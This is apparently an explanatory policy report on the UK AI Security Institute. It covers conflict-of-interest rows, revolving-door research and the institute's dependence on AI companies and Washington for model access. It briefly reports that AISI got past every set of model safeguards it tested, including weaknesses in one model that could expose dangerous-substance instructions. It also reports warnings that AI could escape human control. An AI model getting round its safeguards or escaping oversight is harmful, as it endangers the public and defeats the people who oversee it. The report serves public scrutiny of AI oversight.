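Two days later Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to Narayan and called the plan to keep both jobs a "clear conflict of interest". She asked what checks officials had made, how they would protect commercially valuable information, and whether any conflict would be too serious to manage through recusal.

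The conflict was real because ARIA was paying to use Anthropic's technology. The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job* reported Anthropic's account that Clifford had no part in those commercial discussions and could not see them. ARIA's executives handled them separately, with outside lawyers. Nobody has accused him of acting improperly.

Clifford decided on 6 September to resign from ARIA and announced it the next day. He said he did not want the Anthropic job to become "a distraction from Aria’s incredible work" (Jones, 2026, *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role*). The Guardian reported that pressure from senior MPs had forced him out, but he insisted nobody had asked him to resign. Both could be true, since a public row can make a post hard to keep even if nobody asks for a resignation.

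Onwurah welcomed his resignation but still wanted to see the conflict assessments. Tom Brake of the campaign group Unlock Democracy argued that someone who takes detailed knowledge of AI policy to a company soon after leaving government can weaken the state's position when it later argues for caution. Beeban Kidron, a member of the House of Lords, wanted a clear separation between the interests of technology companies and those of citizens.

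Tom Darling, who runs a campaign group on AI and jobs, raised concerns about British start-ups in openDemocracy's *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK's Sovereign AI*. He argued that Clifford, as ARIA's chair, could see confidential information about companies that Anthropic might want to buy. Darling called for a legally required gap between making policy on an industry and working for it. The Business Appointment Rules would not have created one here, because they cover civil servants and special advisers, and the published terms of Clifford's Downing Street post did not require one. Clifford joined Anthropic thirteen months after leaving that post, when a senior civil servant who had left on the same day would still have been subject to the rules.

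The government asked Clifford to stay at ARIA until 6 November, under tighter conditions, while it looked for a successor. ARIA could not agree any partnership with Anthropic during that period. Clifford had to stay out of decisions about the wider AI sector that might benefit Anthropic disproportionately, and ARIA had to report to the government every two weeks on how the conditions were working. McDonald said he was confident in the conditions but also asked officials to look for ways to strengthen how the new business and science department handles conflicts. He did not directly answer Onwurah's question about whether some conflicts are too serious for recusal.

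## Could ties to AI companies weaken government oversight?

Critics of the revolving door, the movement of people between government and the industry it oversees, mostly worry about regulatory capture, in which a public body ends up serving an industry at the public's expense. This can happen without bribery, because officials may share their former employers' outlook or avoid offending a company they hope to join. An institution that needs companies' cooperation may also go easy on them, regardless of who works for it.

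AISI does not grant or refuse licences, so if AI companies captured it, the signs would be in which tests it ran, what it published and what it told ministers. Those signs would be harder to spot than a regulator approving bad products.

### Sharing the companies' outlook

If former lab staff favoured their old employers, AISI might test Google DeepMind's and OpenAI's models more gently than Anthropic's. Someone could check this by comparing AISI's results with other testers' on the same models, but nobody seems to have published such a comparison. AISI has defeated every set of safeguards it has tested, including OpenAI's, which rules out the crudest favouritism but not a shared blind spot about which questions are worth asking.

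In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving admits he had his "AI lab blinders on" when he underrated independent research. He thinks safety teams at AI companies pursue a fairly narrow set of strategies, partly because they favour work that only a company can do, and partly because of cultural preferences and "a dose of groupthink".

This is good evidence that someone can keep a lab's outlook after moving into government, because he has no obvious reason to invent it. But he was talking about where researchers do their best work, and he did not say he had been lenient towards any company. He was already worried about market pressure on the labs when he joined AISI. He also changed his mind while there, so the outlook can fade.

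The more realistic worry is that AISI's research could become as narrow as the companies' if too many of its senior staff learned the field in the same few places. AISI's defenders can point to the academics and intelligence officials who worked alongside Irving, and to its funding for outside researchers.

### Who dropped bias from AISI's work?

Some critics think AISI pays too much attention to the dangers that interest AI companies and too little to harms that people already suffer. Their best example is the institute's renaming in February 2025, when the government said it would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech", as Meyer (2025) reported in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research institute in London, replied that bias and discrimination were well-established harms. He said the government had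 promised to tackle such harms through AISI, and it was now unclear who would do so.

The public evidence suggests that ministers made this choice. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, presented the changes as his own and linked them to economic growth. Earlier that week Britain had joined the United States in refusing to sign the declaration of an AI summit in Paris, and Meyer saw the new name as part of a wider effort to stay aligned with Donald Trump. On the day of the change, the government also announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore using its AI in public services. Ministers who wanted growth, American goodwill and deals with AI companies had several reasons to narrow AISI's work without prompting from its staff.

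Hogarth defended the decision, saying that AISI had focused on security from the start. That was only partly true, since AISI had invited grant applications on social harms such as bias. Meyer's account doesn't mention Irving or Leung, and their advice is not public, so they may have welcomed the change or argued against it.

The narrower focus has not made things easy for the companies, because security testing has produced most of AISI's embarrassing findings about their models. Meyer also thought AISI no longer seemed to be looking at whether AI could escape human control, but by November 2026 this was the main subject of its letter to Burnham. AISI also continued some work on society, and has since published a large study in *Science* on how AI models persuade people. But none of this addresses Birtwistle's complaint about discrimination.

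### Hoping for a job later

Economists have studied this risk in other fields by looking at how officials treated the firms that later hired them. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, by Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann (2018), examines the US patent office, where examiners decide whether to grant patents. Some examiners later went to work for firms that file patent applications. The paper compares how these examiners treated their future employers with how they treated other firms, and with how their colleagues decided similar cases.

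Patent examiners granted over 10% more patents to firms that later hired them. They were also more generous to other firms they might have wanted to work for, which suggests that they were trying to improve their job prospects as well as repaying firms that had already made an offer. Later inventors cited the extra patents less often, a sign that the examiners had lowered their standards.

Ed deHaan, Simi Kedia and colleagues (2015) got a rather different result in *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes*. They tracked 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, across 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. They measured toughness by the share of investors' losses the SEC recovered, whether it sued the chief executive, and whether criminal charges followed.

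Lawyers who later joined private law firms had generally been tougher, probably because winning hard cases was a good way to impress a future employer. The exception was a group based in Washington, who showed some signs of leniency.

*The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi, 2014) tracks the careers of American bank regulators using published CVs. More people moved between regulators and banks, in both directions, when enforcement was stricter. If banks had been hiring regulators to reward leniency, one would expect fewer regulators to leave for banks at those times. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi thought it more likely that banks wanted people who understood complicated rules. But data on when people moved can't show how any of them treated a particular bank.

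The patent and SEC results are compatible because the jobs are different. A patent examiner can quietly favour a firm in one of thousands of routine decisions, while an SEC lawyer fights cases in public and builds a reputation by winning. AISI does both kinds of work. A tester who breaks a company's safeguards demonstrates a skill that company would want to hire, so ambition should make the tester try harder. A manager deciding how bluntly to word a report, or whether to publish it, is in a position more like the patent examiner's.

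The patent and SEC studies both compare officials' decisions with the jobs they took afterwards. Neither tests whether officials are kinder to a former employer, which is the concern with Irving and Leung, who came from companies. Still, anyone who came from a lab could go back to one, and many of AISI's senior specialists have 24-month contracts. Testing the theory properly would require knowing which AISI staff later joined a lab and how they had treated its models beforehand. The government doesn't publish enough about junior leavers for outsiders to do this.

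Neither Irving nor Leung gives the theory much support so far, since neither has gone back to a company. Irving's alignment research could lead him to work with the labs again, but that is true of almost anyone in the field.

### Who the critics have in mind

Published criticism of Leung or Irving by name is hard to find. Most objections concern people moving the other way, from government to the companies. The main examples in a December 2025 Guardian article on the revolving door were politicians and advisers who had taken technology jobs, including the former Prime Minister Rishi Sunak at Anthropic and Microsoft and the former chancellor George Osborne at OpenAI. The Labour MP Alex Sobel was "deeply concerned" that companies might be hiring such people to water down regulation. The article only briefly discussed people moving from technology into government, and did not mention Leung or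 Irving. The 2026 row over Matt Clifford was also about a public figure joining a company.

There are good reasons for this imbalance. A former minister sells contacts and influence, while a researcher who takes a large pay cut to test models looks public-spirited. But Leung's position deserved more scrutiny than it seems to have received. When AISI published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the government's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, gave both her titles and quoted her praising the report as "the most robust public evidence from a government body so far". She was vouching for her own institute's work while advising a Prime Minister who wanted AI to bring growth. This is normal for a press release, but the Prime Minister would have had good reason to want a second opinion from someone outside AISI, even if Leung had never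 worked at OpenAI.

### Depending on the companies' goodwill

AISI can test models before release only because the companies let it. In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that AISI had early access because it was "very well respected by developers", according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). AISI might soften a report to keep that respect. Evidence of this would be AISI toning down or delaying a finding at a company's request, or a company cutting off access after a harsh report. There is no public example of AISI toning down or delaying a finding for a company.

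Relying on AI companies for access to their models can also weaken oversight more subtly. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* (May 2024) drew on conversations with dozens of people in and around AI testing. Many testers thought current methods served the companies' interests better than the public's. Companies preferred to test performance and risks to their reputation, and they usually let outsiders prompt a model but not see the data behind it. AISI's access has improved since then, but the companies still control how much it sees.

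On 4 August 2026, AISI published its report on the accident in its cyber tests, which involved Anthropic's Mythos 5 model. Five weeks later, Kelly (2026) reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that Anthropic had, for the first time, left AISI out of testing before a release. At first, Anthropic appeared to be punishing AISI for its criticism.

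A better explanation emerged on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until American agencies had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A senior official said the policy applied to every new frontier model and was meant to secure American systems before partners got the models. Anthropic had already said, when it announced Mythos 5.1, that it was working with the US government to widen access. It also kept cooperating with AISI on the earlier incident, and in October it published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* alongside an independent report on AISI's website. Anthropic probably would not have done this if it had wanted revenge.

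Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, noted that Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI had released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, two days before Politico's story. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) relayed an 11 October report by the Telegraph that the White House had reversed its position and companies could again share models early with AISI.

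The usual figure of 17 days for the interruption is the time between the two newspaper reports. The interruption was longer for Anthropic's models, since AISI's exclusion from testing Mythos 5.1 was public by 9 September, at least 32 days before the reversal.

Personal ties made no visible difference. Leung, formerly of OpenAI, was still AISI's chief technology officer when the White House made its request, and Anthropic had announced Clifford's appointment a week before the Mythos 5.1 story, but the models still stopped coming. *Britain Regains Its Status as a Privileged US Partner in AI* (Kunitsyna, 2026), a Russian state media summary of the Telegraph's report, attributed the reversal to pressure from Narayan, the AI minister. The source is weak, but a minister plausibly had more influence with the White House than a former OpenAI employee. Friendly private calls may also have helped,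 though nobody has reported any.

The episode is therefore stronger evidence of AISI's dependence on Washington than of its staff's loyalties. It was not the first such intervention of the year. A peer told the Lords that in June the Trump administration had given Anthropic less than 90 minutes to cut off access to Mythos and Fable, a related model with more safeguards, for anyone who wasn't American. By July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) was describing a shift of power over new models from the companies to the government. Dependence on Washington has not made British ministers noticeably quieter, though. As access returned in October, they were preparing to call for tougher security and international regulation, according to *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026).

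### Should AISI have legal powers?

Many of AISI's critics want legislation to end this reliance on goodwill. The Ada Lovelace Institute argued in 2024 that AISI and other regulators should be able to demand models, training data and documents, and to block releases that seem too dangerous. It compared the voluntary system to letting a drug company set the standards for testing its own drugs, with no regulator able to refuse approval. It also warned that this kind of safety regulation typically costs over £100 million a year, well above AISI's regular budget. The campaign group ControlAI wants AISI to become an independent regulator that can enforce safety standards.

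In 2026, AISI found ways around the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5 before its public launch, including weaknesses that could have exposed instructions for making dangerous substances. In the June debate, a peer complained that Anthropic had released the model anyway and asked for a legal power to delay or stop such launches. The minister replied that AISI had tested the models, that the government had advised companies on how to protect themselves, and that existing regulators were best placed to handle the risks in their own sectors. That was a reason to leave most uses of AI to other regulators, but the minister didn't explain who could stop a launch if AISI and the developer disagreed.

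The Tony Blair Institute, in *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*, makes the main argument against turning AISI into a regulator. It wants AISI to be independent of ministers but thinks regulatory powers would threaten its status as a trusted technical body. Companies might well share less with an organisation that could use the information against them. The think tank is not neutral, since it gets part of its funding from the foundation of Larry Ellison, founder of the technology company Oracle. But the argument doesn't depend on who makes it, and one could partly address the concern by letting AISI do the testing while a different body makes the decisions.

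In its reply to the Commons science committee's 2024 report, the government agreed that AI needed its own legislation and promised to put AISI on a statutory footing, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. By October 2025 it was more guarded. When a peer asked whether AISI would get binding regulatory functions, Baroness Lloyd did not say yes or no in her written answer for the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology, *AI Security Institute* (2025), but said that existing regulators should regulate most AI systems at the point of use.

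In *Guardrails for growth*, published in November 2026, MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in Britain's approach to AI, including the lack of legal powers to get access to models, make companies report incidents and halt a release. The MPs called AISI's work "invaluable" but said voluntary cooperation could not guarantee that anyone would act when AISI and a company disagreed about safety.

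Burnham responded to some of these concerns on 30 November, when he set out four principles for AI to a committee of senior MPs. He wanted humans to keep control, developers to be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts to check their work, and AI to serve the public good. He said the experts might work inside the labs, according to a transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*. He called the principles the start of a conversation and did not announce a law to enforce them. He also said his intervention had come partly from direct talks with leading labs, including Anthropic, where some people thought governments needed to step in, so the heads of AI companies can evidently reach the Prime Minister without a former employee at AISI.

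A legal right to test models would help AISI deal with a reluctant company, but it would probably have helped much less against the White House. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee itself pointed out that most of the leading developers have their headquarters in the United States or China, beyond Britain's jurisdiction. Britain could make testing a condition of selling AI to its nearly 70 million people, as the Ada Lovelace Institute suggested. If the US government then told a company not to comply, the company might release its model later in Britain than elsewhere.

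### Answering to Parliament

AISI keeps much of its research confidential, often for good reason, since publishing a working attack on a model's safeguards would help criminals. But secrecy makes it hard to know whether AISI has ever held back a finding to please a company. MPs therefore need to be able to question its leaders.

On 7 September 2026, Liam Byrne, who chairs what was then the Business and Trade Committee, wrote to Henry de Zoete, director of the AI Security Institute (AISI), to complain about the committee's difficulty in arranging a meeting. According to his letter, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, the committee had asked for a meeting in July and heard nothing definite for almost two months. AISI had then offered a date during the party conference recess, when MPs would be away. "This is not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament", Byrne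 wrote, and he asked for a reply by 15 September.

AISI had some excuse, because that summer it changed directors, moved to a different part of government and dealt with the accident in its cyber tests. Two months is still a long time to wait for a date, especially when MPs needed the evidence for an inquiry. But poor handling of a parliamentary request is weak evidence of capture, because overstretched public bodies often handle such requests badly.

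AISI has been more open about uncomfortable findings than about its meetings. It published an account of an accident in its testing, and has repeatedly published weaknesses in the models of companies it relies on for access. In a November letter to Burnham, now public, it warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations", with no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems, as The Straits Times reported in *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). AISI would be unlikely to give the Prime Minister this warning if it were trying to please AI companies.
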